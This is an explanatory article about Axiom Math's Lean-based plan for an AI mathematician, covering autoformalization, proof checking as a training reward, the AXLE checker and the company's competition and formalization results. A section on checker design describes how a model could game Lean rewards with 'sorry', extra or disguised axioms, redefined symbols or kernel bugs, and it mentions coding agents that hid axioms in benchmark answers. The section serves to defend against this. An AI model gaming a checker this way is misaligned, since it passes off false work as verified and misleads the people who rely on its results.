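# Axiom Math's plan for a self-improving AI mathematician built on Lean

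## What Axiom proposes to build, and what Lean does

Axiom Math is a California company developing an AI system to do research mathematics. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, founded it with Shubho Sengupta, a former AI researcher at Meta. Preqin's investment-database profile, *Axiom Math*, lists 2025 as the founding year and Axiom Quant Inc. as the legal name. Thought Economics's interview with Hong describes the mission as building a "self-improving, superintelligent reasoner", starting with an AI mathematician. The company came into public view in October 2025 with $64 million from investors at a $300 million valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025). In March 2026 it raised another $200 million at a $1.6 billion valuation. By then, as the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom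 raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) suggests, Axiom was pitching its system for software as well as theorems, and both uses depend on Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians ordinarily write proofs in prose, and other mathematicians decide by reading whether to believe them. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a person or an AI system writes definitions, statements and proofs so exactly that a computer can check every step. Here is a small theorem, that the sum of two odd numbers is even:

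```lean
theorem odd_plus_odd (m n : ℕ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) : Even (m + n) :=
  hm.add_odd hn
```

The first line is the formal statement. It introduces two natural numbers, `m` and `n`, and two assumptions, `hm` (that `m` is odd) and `hn` (that `n` is odd). The claim, `Even (m + n)`, comes after the last single colon. The second line is the proof. It cites the known theorem `Odd.add_odd` and applies it to the two assumptions.

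That known theorem comes from Mathlib, the large, human-reviewed library of mathematics in Lean, and so do the definitions of "odd" and "even". In Mathlib a number is odd if it equals 2*k* + 1 for some *k*, and even if it equals *r* + *r* for some *r*. Without the library, anyone writing these two lines would have to define both terms and then show that if *m* = 2*a* + 1 and *n* = 2*b* + 1, then *m* + *n* = (*a* + *b* + 1) + (*a* + *b* + 1).

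Lean expands the second line into a complete proof with every step explicit. The kernel, a small core program, then checks that proof against a fixed set of logical rules and accepts or rejects it. If the author changes `Even` to `Odd` in the claim, Lean rejects the proof, and no other second line would work because the new claim is false. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it looks. However, the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement captures what a mathematician had in mind.

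The kernel can work this way because Lean treats a proof as a kind of program. Most programming languages sort values into types, such as numbers and pieces of text, and a type checker rejects a function that is declared to return a number but returns text. The Curry–Howard correspondence, from twentieth-century logic, matches statements with types and proofs with programs. A proof of "if A, then B" becomes a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. In the parity example, the evidence that *m* is odd is a number *a* together with a check that *m* = 2*a* + 1, and likewise *b* for *n*. The proof is a function that takes this evidence and returns the number *a* + *b* + 1, together with a check that doubling it gives *m* + *n*. For 3 and 5, *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, so the function returns 4, and doubling 4 gives 8. Nobody has to run the function, because the theorem holds once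 a program of the right type exists. Checking a proof therefore comes down to checking types, which is mechanical. The correspondence also explains the interest in software, because "this function always returns a sorted list" is a statement too, and Lean can check a proof of it in the same way.

Few Lean proofs are as short as two lines. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), a commentary on its results in the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, describes a problem about counting permutations. Axiom's staff could sketch the argument in a couple of paragraphs, but the Lean proof ran to 2,054 lines because it had to include every corner case that a human reader would accept without proof. Axiom's system took 518 minutes to produce it. In *Formalize everything, now!*, Asher (2026) recalls that in late 2024 every proof Lean accepted was correct, but writing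 one was slow and tedious. People writing Lean proofs therefore rely heavily on existing results in Mathlib, whose coverage is uneven. In Turing Post's interview *What AI Is Missing for Real Reasoning?*, Hong called it wonderful in algebra and analysis but thin in geometry, topology and partial differential equations.

### Learning from a score

A language model first learns by predicting the next fragment of a text. In reinforcement learning, the model then makes attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score (the reward signal), and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Axiom plans to get the score from Lean. If a model writes a hundred proofs of the parity theorem and Lean accepts four, the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the choices in those four become more probable, and the model moves on to other theorems. The model can learn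 this way without a worked solution to copy, as long as the score separates good attempts from bad ones.

### The founding essay

Axiom set out that plan in an essay, *Building The Reasoning Engine at Axiom*, which was almost certainly public by early November 2025. The podcast page for TWIML AI's *Building an AI Mathematician with Carina Hong* (2025), dated 4 November, lists the essay among the episode's resources. Axiom's *Attacking Hard Open Problems* (2025), dated 23 November, also mentions an earlier post that laid out the company's vision. The essay has three parts, each with a nickname.

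Autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into Lean, is the "data factory" because it would produce Lean code for a model to learn from. Hong told Turing Post that about 10 million tokens (word fragments) of Lean code existed, against more than a trillion of Python. A model needs far more Lean than that to learn to write it well, and Hong did not think that paying experts to write it by hand would scale. Axiom compares autoformalization to a compiler, which turns code a person can read into instructions a machine can execute. Compilers translate in only one direction, and nobody recovers a programmer's intentions from machine code, but Axiom also wants to translate Lean proofs back into prose that a mathematician can learn from.

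The "algorithmic core" of Axiom's plan is formal verification. Lean checks a proof and returns a yes or no, which can serve as a reward at whatever scale computing power allows. AI models that grade proofs are dependable on arguments that resemble earlier ones but unreliable on new ones. Axiom's essay compares these models to experienced gold rush prospectors, who can recognize familiar ore by eye but disagree about exotic ore, and compares Lean to an assay, which gives consistent results for both. Axiom also makes a much larger speculation, that a system that learns to navigate mathematics may pick up rules that physical reality must also obey. The company calls this a hope and offers no experiment to test it, and the rest of the plan does not depend on it.

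The "discovery engine" is a loop of conjecturing and proving with three components. The knowledge base stores definitions, theorems and proofs, and records which results depend on which. The conjecturer proposes new statements, and the prover tries to prove them. Hong told Turing Post that the prover would be a hybrid: a language model reasons informally and sketches an argument, while Lean supplies the rigour. She contrasted this with AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which she described as purely formal.

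### One theorem's route through the system

The parity theorem can stand in for the much harder statements Axiom has in mind. Suppose the knowledge base contains the definitions of odd and even and the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, but nothing yet about sums of odd numbers. From this, the conjecturer proposes two candidates in English, one saying that the sum of two odd numbers is odd and the other that it is even.

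Autoformalization turns each candidate into a formal statement, and the even-sum candidate becomes the first line of the Lean example above. A search for counterexamples immediately refutes the odd-sum candidate, since 1 + 1 = 2. In Axiom's essay, the library stores refuted statements as well as proved ones. The prover then takes the even-sum candidate. This imagined library lacks the shortcut `Odd.add_odd`, so the prover has to find the number *a* + *b* + 1 itself. For a long proof, the conjecturer would also suggest intermediate steps, a second job that Axiom gives it in the November post. The prover submits attempts, and the kernel rejects some before eventually accepting one.

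The theorem now joins the knowledge base, with links to the definitions it uses, and is translated back into English for human readers. The prover can cite it in later proofs, and the conjecturer can build on it, for instance by proposing that the sum of any *k* odd numbers is even exactly when *k* is even. Training uses the whole record, including failures, to improve both models. In Hong's account to Turing Post, the conjecturer sets its next problems based on what the prover gets right and wrong. Axiom expects the effects to compound, with a richer library leading to better conjectures and more proof attempts leading to better models.

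### Why 2025

Axiom gives three reasons why the attempt had become possible, and Hong repeated them on the TWIML AI podcast. Neural networks had begun to reason, and their reasoning improved with more computing power, larger models and more data. Lean had matured enough for serious mathematics to be written in it. Language models could now write code reliably, including in formal languages.

The point about code matters most for proof search. At any step, a proof can continue in infinitely many ways. Someone proving the parity theorem from scratch has to name a number whose double is *m* + *n*, and any arithmetical expression is a legal guess. A program that tried expressions blindly could find short proofs, but long ones would involve too many possibilities to check. A model trained on a lot of code and mathematics can narrow the search to a few likely continuations. Hong told Turing Post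 that researchers were excited about formal verification in the 1980s too, but they had no language models to pair with it.

These are good reasons to expect progress on proving and translation, but much weaker reasons to expect progress on the conjecturer. Better reasoning, a mature Lean and fluent code all help a system work on a statement it already has, but none of them gives it a way to judge which statements are worth pursuing. Axiom nevertheless concludes from the three trends that engines could "conjecture and prove infinite theorems with zero human involvement". Hong was more guarded in the interview, where she named conjecturing and intuition among the company's main bottlenecks and called the problem very difficult.

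### Aims and existing systems

The essay presents no finished Axiom system. The translator, the prover, the conjecturer, the knowledge base and the loop that joins them were all aims. Of the things the essay discusses, only Lean, code-writing language models and the founding team's earlier research already existed, and the first two were largely other people's work. Axiom described work under way when it wrote that it "is building" the reasoning engine and that it was "training systems", but the present tense elsewhere can mislead. For example, the essay describes the knowledge base as the entire corpus of mathematics, indexed and searchable, when only a fraction of mathematics existed in Lean in any form.

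In a post from late November 2025, Axiom said it was still building the prover. The working tools in the post belonged to a separate effort that does not use Lean. One of them, PatternBoost, generates many candidate objects, such as graphs, keeps the best, trains a model on those and repeats. Researchers used it to find counterexamples to a graph theory conjecture that had stood for 30 years. Such a tool could plausibly refute conjectures in the loop.

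Axiom has since turned several of its aims into systems. Its theorem-proving system, AxiomProver, solved all twelve problems from the December 2025 Putnam in Lean, eight of them within the exam's time limit, and Axiom published the proofs in January 2026. In March the company opened AXLE, its proof-checking service, to the public. *Releasing AXLE* (Schneidman, Xin and Cummins, 2026) reports that the service had already handled millions of internal requests, some of them for training Axiom's own models, so Lean's checks were by then part of that training. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how AxiomProver translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, which a separate checker verifies. Five journals had accepted papers based on AxiomProver's proofs.

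In November 2026, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced something like a knowledge base, a Lean version of a reference work on algebraic geometry. Lean had lacked much of the groundwork for that field. The original work has about 7,500 pages and the translation has about 16 million lines, or more than 2,000 lines a page. AI agents did the translating, and Axiom credits Mathlib with making it possible. Size alone does not make such a library useful, and a few weeks earlier *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) had warned that formalizing everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage if people did it badly.

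None of these releases includes a conjecturer. In January 2026 Axiom summed up its way of working as "humans pose problems, machines find proofs", and in the Stacks Project the statements came from a text that hundreds of mathematicians had written over two decades. In March 2026 SiliconANGLE wrote that Axiom already operated as a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which checked proofs are fed back into training. That can make a prover better at the problems people give it, but the loop in the founding essay also needs a machine that chooses the problems.

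## Proof checking as the source of reward

The prover is the most developed part of Axiom's plan, and Axiom expects Lean to keep improving it. According to the founding essay, Lean, unlike a model acting as judge, is as reliable on unfamiliar proofs as on familiar ones. New mathematics contains many unfamiliar arguments, so a prover that learns from Lean's verdicts should get a more accurate reward than one that learns from a model's grades.

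### Other ways to score mathematics

The simplest alternative is to check only the final answer. If the answer to a problem is 7, a short program can score every attempt. But a model can reach 7 through a faulty argument, and a problem that begins "prove that" has no number to check. In *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, an interview by Madrona, a venture firm that has backed Axiom from the start, Hong said that mathematics is most interesting when the reward is for the proof instead of a numerical answer.

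Someone or something then has to grade the proofs. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Scaling Past Informal AI* (2026), Hong argued that expert graders run out as the mathematics gets harder. Few people could grade a result from the Langlands program, a web of deep conjectures linking number theory to other fields. Model judges are plentiful, but they add randomness to the score. She conceded that a laboratory with unlimited money could keep going this way. She expects a system that combines prose reasoning with Lean to be very strong.

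Since then, OpenAI has evidently produced a great deal of research mathematics without a Lean proof of every result, more than that argument might suggest. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, describes 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, fewer than half of them with any Lean code. A sign error, the kind of mistake Lean exists to catch, has since forced the retraction of three of the papers without Lean code.

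### What a verdict costs

Checking a proof of ordinary length in Lean takes little computing time. In *AXLE*, Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 proofs of competition problems through Axiom's checking service on a single eight-processor machine. The batch took about 40 minutes, with a median of about one second per proof. Restarting Lean for each proof took twice as long, mainly because Lean had to reload Mathlib each time. By June 2026 the service had processed more than 500 million requests.

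Larger proofs take more computing resources to check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and the Xena post describes running out of memory while trying to compile it. Compiling it required a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic supplied. Lean therefore needs much less computing power to check many short proofs for training than to check a few enormous ones.

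### Sample efficiency and compounding

Hong also claims that verified proofs improve sample efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of data. She told Latent Space that this lets a startup match much larger laboratories, and cited the Putnam result as evidence. One plausible reason is that a wrong grade teaches a model an error that later examples have to correct. But Axiom has not published measurements of how its models' performance improves with more data, so the claim rests on the final scores.

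Hong calls the longer-term benefit "compounding", and her example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. He found remarkable formulas by intuition before he went to Cambridge, where G. H. Hardy pressed him to write proofs. Hong says that writing proofs made him a more powerful mathematician and let later generations build on his theorems. The comparison fits the knowledge base, because a prover can build on a checked theorem without the risk of a hidden mistake in its proof. It fits the reward less well, because Hardy could explain what was wrong with an argument and a score of 0 doesn't. Lean's error messages do provide some explanation, which a prover can use to revise a failed attempt.

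### From verdicts to training

Axiom has not published its training algorithm, so this example uses a common method that may differ from Axiom's. Suppose a model writes eight proofs of one theorem and Lean accepts two. Each accepted proof gets a reward of 1 and each rejected proof 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. The algorithm subtracts the mean from each reward, giving accepted proofs a score of +0.75 and rejected proofs −0.25. It then changes the model to make proofs with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the score.

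| Accepted, out of 8 | Mean reward | Score of an accepted attempt | Score of a rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none rejected |

If Lean accepts none or all of the eight, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing. A single success among failures is reinforced most strongly. Training therefore needs theorems that the model can prove some of the time, so the choice of tasks is important.

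Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm that works this way. It usually also divides each score by the spread of the group's rewards, which would turn +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. GRPO turns rewards into changes to the model, but the rewards have to come from another source, and Lean is one possibility. The article that Latent Space published with the interview mixes up these two parts of the process when it contrasts Lean with "statistical signals like GRPO".

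Suppose a language model judge replaces Lean, grades the same eight attempts, and accepts the two correct proofs plus one with a serious gap. The mean reward is now 0.375, and all three accepted attempts score +0.625, so GRPO reinforces the flawed argument as strongly as the correct ones. Lean would avoid that error, but it gives a sound proof that misspells the name of one theorem the same 0 as nonsense, whereas a judge could give it partial credit.

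### How Axiom trains its prover

Hong gave Latent Space only an outline of the company's training. Axiom starts with existing language models, preferably open ones, that already handle English and probably code. It then trains them further on Lean data, using supervised fine-tuning (in which a model imitates examples) and reinforcement learning. AxiomProver combines several of these models with AXLE's tools. Hong called much of this a standard pipeline that Axiom tries to innovate on.

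ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025), a summary of the interview, is more definite than Hong was. It lists continued pre-training, in which a model reads a large body of specialized text, as part of the process, while Hong said Axiom might consider a similar stage, mid-training, later. ZenML also says Axiom already uses Lean's verdicts as the reward, while Hong said that AXLE's strict checker, `verify_proof`, "can be a reward". Axiom very probably does use the verdicts this way, because it has used AXLE to train its models and Xin and colleagues designed the checker with reinforcement learning in mind. Whether Axiom combines them with other rewards is unknown.

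The base model may limit what this training can achieve. Hong compared the problem to coaching a person without much talent, who might still do worse than an uncoached Ramanujan. She also told Madrona that Axiom benefits when ordinary language models improve. A better model writes a better proof in prose, which the prover can turn into a Lean outline with gaps before filling them in. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a proof. Hong considered this method too expensive for a startup.

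AxiomProver instead splits a goal into smaller goals, splits those again if necessary, and backtracks when an approach fails. Hong told Latent Space that its proof trees had grown from 40 nodes to 4,000. Xin and colleagues demonstrate the basic technique on a small theorem that the greatest common divisor of two odd numbers, 2*m* + 1 and 2*n* + 1, divides 2(*m* − *n*). The greatest common divisor of 15 and 9, for example, is 3, which divides 6.

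A language model's first attempt at this proof failed, but its plan was sensible. The plan was to show that the divisor divides the difference of the two numbers, and then rewrite the difference as 2(*m* − *n*). AXLE turned each step into a separate lemma. The model proved the first, an automatic repair tool proved the second, and AXLE merged the pieces into a proof that passed the final check. The process needed only two calls to a language model.

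Splitting a theorem into lemmas could help with training as well as search. A model that fails all eight attempts at a long theorem gets no signal, but it may prove one of the lemmas in three attempts out of eight. Axiom has not said whether its models earn separate rewards for lemmas.

### What the checker has to rule out

A Lean file can compile without proving the theorem it is supposed to prove. The easiest way is to use `sorry`, a placeholder that tells Lean to accept a step without proof:

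```lean
theorem odd_plus_odd (m n : ℕ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) : Even (m + n) := by
  sorry
```

Lean gives a warning but still compiles a file that has `sorry` in place of a proof. People use `sorry` while working on long proofs, but a model that earned a reward for it would soon learn to use it for every theorem. A model can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and derive the theorem from that. Or it can prove an easier theorem under the same name, for example by redefining a familiar symbol. Xin and colleagues mention coding agents that put disguised axioms in their answers to a mathematics benchmark.

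AXLE's `verify_proof` takes two files, one with the formal statement and one with the proposed proof. It rejects the proof if it contains `sorry`, uses any axiom beyond three standard ones, or proves a statement that differs from the one in the first file. It also rejects code that Lean marks as unsafe, because such code can bypass the kernel. *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* (2026), a paper with a proof by AxiomProver, explains how readers can repeat the check by pasting the two files into AXLE. Like the kernel, `verify_proof` takes the formal statement as given.

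Axiom made `verify_proof` fast by leaving out some protection. The tool relies on everything in the file having reached Lean through the normal route, where the kernel checks it. Unlike the stricter tools SafeVerify and Comparator, it does not run the kernel again. On 1,000 real requests to AXLE, Xin and colleagues measured a median time of 0.97 seconds for `verify_proof`, 10.1 seconds for SafeVerify and 95.7 seconds for Comparator. `verify_proof` agreed with Comparator in all 938 cases where Comparator finished in time. It disagreed with SafeVerify in seven of 999 cases, all because of how Lean names private definitions rather than because of a false proof.

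That agreement is limited evidence that `verify_proof` catches false proofs, because both tools rejected the proof in 880 of the 938 cases. A false proof could have slipped through only among the 58 that `verify_proof` accepted, and finding no errors in 58 random cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. Xin and colleagues also recommend a stricter checker for proofs from untrusted sources. A model in training is arguably such a source, since reinforcement learning will strengthen any trick that earns a reward. Running Comparator only on accepted proofs would be a practical precaution. At its median speed, it would check 58 of them in about an hour and a half.

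### The kernel bugs of July 2026

Even strict checkers depend on Lean's kernel, and in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs that could make the kernel accept a false theorem. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). That bug added little danger, because an attacker able to exploit it already had easier attacks available, and it did not affect Comparator.

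The bug that Ramana Kumar discovered was more serious because it worked even against Comparator, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges. Kumar had used AI to help write a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. Lean accepted it only because of the bug. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying that they published a fix one hour after receiving the report. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but it had another, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both.

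An honest proof attempt is very unlikely to trigger such a bug, so Lean remains far more dependable than a model judge. Xin and colleagues had seen no false proof get past `verify_proof` in normal use. But rare errors matter more in training than in ordinary use. If one attempt in eight exploits a bug and the other seven fail, the exploit scores +0.875 and the model becomes more likely to repeat it. Lean's developers responded to the July bugs by promising more testing and more independent checkers, which would make a single mistake less likely to let a false proof past all of them.

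### Results in competitions

AxiomProver took the Putnam on December 6, 2025, receiving the problems from an official proctor as each session began. The repository Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* gives figures for all twelve solutions, including these four:

| Problem | Solved | Time (minutes) | Tokens | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | During the exam | 110 | 7 million | 652 |
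| A5 | After the exam | 518 | 9.1 million | 2,054 |
| B3 | During the exam | 43 | 2.9 million | 340 |
| B6 | After the exam | 494 | 21 million | 1,019 |

The twelve proofs together took about 105 million tokens and nearly 12,000 lines. Proof length was a poor measure of the effort required, since B6 took more than twice as many tokens as A5 but half as many lines. The times are harder to interpret. Axiom lists 354 minutes for B5, which AxiomProver solved during the exam, but each session lasts only three hours. The figure may be the total time for several agents working in parallel.

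Anyone can check the published proofs with SafeVerify, so their correctness does not depend on Axiom's word. Hong often compares AxiomProver's 120 points with the top student's 110 and the 103 scored by DeepSeek's model, the best general language model tested. The comparison with students is weaker evidence because they had six hours, while AxiomProver solved eight problems within the time limit, for 80 points, and earned the other 40 later. Latent Space notes that nobody knows what the others would have scored with more time. But AxiomProver was at a disadvantage in one respect, because students can earn partial credit for an incomplete argument, while Lean accepts only a complete one.

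AxiomProver also scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

### Results on verified code

*Verina* (2025) is a benchmark of 189 programming problems that tests whether an AI system can write code, specify precisely what the code should do, and prove in Lean that the code meets the specification. Hong told Latent Space that AxiomProver, unchanged since the Putnam, had solved 187 of the problems. She described the task as producing code together with a proof, but the accompanying Latent Space article calls the task "ProofGen", the part of the benchmark that tests proofs alone. The article also says that Axiom had not officially reported the result.

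*Aristotle Learns to Code*, from Axiom's competitor Harmonic, reports that Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, resolved 183 of the 189 problems using the code and specifications supplied with the benchmark. It proved the code correct in 160 cases and showed that the code did not meet its specification in the other 23. In one of those 23, the specification for finding the most frequent numbers in a list mishandled ties. If the code does fail its specification in all 23, no prover can prove more than 166 of the original problems correct. In that case, Axiom's 187 must include disproofs, come from a corrected version of the benchmark, or involve code that AxiomProver wrote itself.

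The scores that Hong compares with Axiom's 99% are also from a different kind of test. She gave 11–12% for two specialized models, DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover, and for the COPRA system. For an OpenAI model, she recalled about 3.6% on a single attempt and 22% when the model could revise its answer, so revision alone raised the score about sixfold. AxiomProver is a full system that can keep revising. Harmonic's 96.8% is the closest comparison, and it suggests a much smaller lead, if the two companies did the same task.

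### Separating the reward from the rest of the system

These results show that AxiomProver is a strong prover, but they cannot show how much of its strength comes from using Lean as the reward. The base models, Lean training data, goal splitting and computing power also contribute. In January 2026 Axiom promised a technical report on AxiomProver that might have separated these effects, but it had apparently not appeared by early December. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* lists new theorems from September onward but no such report, and the June paper on AXLE does not describe how Axiom trained the prover.

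Lean also helps during the exam itself. Suppose a model trained without reinforcement learning can prove a certain theorem once in eight attempts. If it makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (7/8)^50, or about 99.9%. Lean then identifies the correct proof. A perfect score could therefore come largely from using Lean to filter attempts, even if using it as a reward in training contributed little.

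A direct test would be to train two copies of the same base model on the same theorems, with the same algorithm and computing budget, using Lean to reward one copy and a model judge to reward the other. Both would then take a new exam with equal numbers of attempts and the same access to Lean. Axiom has published no such experiment. The exam would need more than one run per problem. In *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, a discussion among Lean users started by Zhao (2026), Joseph Myers suggested having several AI systems make many independent attempts at each problem. Researchers could then measure how often each system succeeds, how long it takes and which methods it finds.

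## Translating ordinary mathematics into Lean

A prover that learns by having Lean check its proofs needs many Lean statements to attempt, but most mathematics exists only in prose. In her interview with Turing Post, Hong described a cold-start problem in which models translate mathematics into Lean badly because they have seen so little Lean, and little Lean exists because translation is hard. Once a system can translate well, every textbook it translates provides training examples and theorems that the prover can look up and cite.

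### Into Lean and back

In Axiom's comparison with compilers, intuition is the top layer and Lean is the bottom one. Translating downward would let a mathematician try out dozens of strategies in prose while the system works out the details of each. Translating upward, which Axiom calls autoinformalization, would let the system explain in prose any patterns it had found in Lean that people had missed.

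Translating mathematics into Lean differs from compiling a program because mathematical prose relies on conventions that authors often leave unstated, and a translator has to guess them. A programming language has exact rules, so engineers can test whether a compiler preserves a program's meaning. Translation from Lean back into prose also seems to have developed more slowly. In May 2026, according to Axios, human mathematicians were still writing the explanations that accompanied AxiomProver's proofs.

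### Proofs and statements

A university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, distinguishes translating a proof from translating a statement. Lean can check a translated proof. If the translator misreads a step in a textbook's proof of the parity theorem, Lean's kernel will usually reject the result. If the misreading produces a different valid argument, the theorem is still proved. But Lean can't check whether a translated statement matches the original, because the original is in English.

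Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Here are a faulty translation like Buzzard's and a corrected one:

```lean
-- False: take a = b = c = 0 and n = 3
def FermatWrong : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

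-- Fermat's Last Theorem
def FermatRight : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In Lean the natural numbers, `ℕ`, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Both definitions compile, because a false statement can still be well-formed. The first is false, so nobody can prove it, and the error is likely to be noticed.

A mistranslation that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the translator writes "for some *n*" instead of "for every *n*". The new statement is that for any positive *a*, *b* and *c* there is at least one *n* ≥ 3 with *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. A student could prove that. If *a* or *b* is at least as large as *c*, every *n* works, and if *c* is larger than both, *cⁿ* exceeds the sum once *n* is large enough. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think the system had proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

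Most tests of provers don't cover this problem. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) points out that theorem-proving benchmarks supply fixed formal statements, whereas a translator has to write them. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore no evidence that a system translates faithfully.

### How much errors matter in training

A mistranslated statement can still be useful practice, because Lean correctly checks proofs against the statement as written. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had a language model translate competition problems into Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant, and 25.3% of the translations were perfect. Training an existing prover on the translated theorems still raised its success rate on the miniF2F benchmark from 29.6% to 35.2%.

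Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the main published precedent for translating mathematics into Lean at scale. According to the team's 2025 paper in *Nature*, AlphaProof was trained by reinforcement learning on millions of automatically translated problems. It tried both to prove and to disprove each statement, so even a translation that produced a false statement could provide a reward. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, however, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. One bad translation among millions has little effect on training, but a mistranslated contest problem could make its solution worthless.

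AlphaProof is good evidence that Axiom's "data factory" can work, at least for competition mathematics. It is weaker evidence for research mathematics, where a statement may depend on long chains of definitions that Mathlib lacks and the translator must also get right.

### Checking a translated statement

ZenML's summary of Hong's interview describes two partial remedies. One is to use test cases. GasStationManager, a contributor to a Lean forum, explained in *Autoformalization of Coding Problems* (2024) that if a programming problem comes with sample inputs and outputs, a faithful specification should agree with them. Suppose a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in ascending order. For the input [3, 1, 2], it accepts the correct output [1, 2, 3] but also an empty list. Testing wrong outputs as well as right ones reveals that the specification doesn't require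 the output to have the same elements as the input. Test cases are harder to find for a theorem that nobody has proved, and ZenML notes that such problems give the translator little information to work from.

The other remedy is round-trip translation, in which the system turns Lean into prose, turns the prose back into Lean, and checks whether the two Lean versions are equivalent. This can catch a dropped assumption, but it could easily miss the error in Buzzard's example. The faulty statement becomes "for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*", which translates back into Lean as `ℕ`, so the two versions match. An English reader who starts counting at 1 would also miss the error.

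Hong told Latent Space that "humans are bad at specifying everything we want". She imagines the AI suggesting, in conversation, cases the person may have overlooked. For Fermat's Last Theorem, asking "what if *a* is 0?" would have been enough to expose the overlooked case, but for a theorem with thousands of lines of definitions, someone still has to think of the right questions.

### The classification of finite simple groups

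Axiom's largest translation so far is of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that mathematicians had good reason to want checked. A group describes symmetry. A cube, for example, has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, and doing one rotation after another always gives one of the 24. Finite groups break down into simple groups roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists every finite simple group: the cyclic groups of prime size, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

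About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which spans roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but a large gap remained, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with another 1,221 pages.

In October 2026, Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). That is nearly 2,900 lines for each original page. The project's website, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues' *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, reports 2.05 million declarations and names 31 human contributors.

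People did much of the planning. Huxiu reports that engineers and mathematicians divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Lead agents broke down the difficult arguments, while others searched for existing results or wrote Lean. An agent that needed an unproved result could pass it to another agent. The agents wrote code so quickly that rechecking it in Lean became a bottleneck, so Axiom's engineers had to build a distributed caching system. Huxiu credits AxiomProver with the work but does not name the language models inside it, so it is hard to judge how much Axiom's own training contributed.

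The agents found hundreds of problems in the published proof. Most were typographical errors, mistakes in tables or missing assumptions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps show that the list of simple groups is complete.

*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines the terms needed to understand the theorem. An involution is an element that undoes itself when repeated, such as a swap. Its centralizer is the set of elements that commute with it, meaning that the two can be applied in either order with the same result. Every finite group *G* has an odd core, *O*(*G*), which is its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (Normal subgroups are the ones that can serve as factors when a group is broken down.) *G* is unbalanced if, for some involution, the odd core of the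 centralizer does not lie inside *O*(*G*).

The alternating group on seven symbols, which has 2,520 elements, is an example. One of its involutions swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The three rotations of 5, 6 and 7, including the one that moves nothing, commute with this involution and form the odd core of its centralizer. But the whole group is simple, so its only normal subgroups are itself and the identity, and its odd core contains only the identity. The group is therefore unbalanced, and the theorem classifies all such groups.

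Axiom began with a proof that John Walter published in 1986. Walter claimed that applying a certain operation to a group in a particular family always gives a group in the same family. The agents found a counterexample, PSL₂(49), a group of two-by-two matrices over a number system with 49 elements. Applying the operation to PSL₂(49) produces a group that Walter's family explicitly excludes because 7 is a Mersenne prime (a prime one less than a power of 2).

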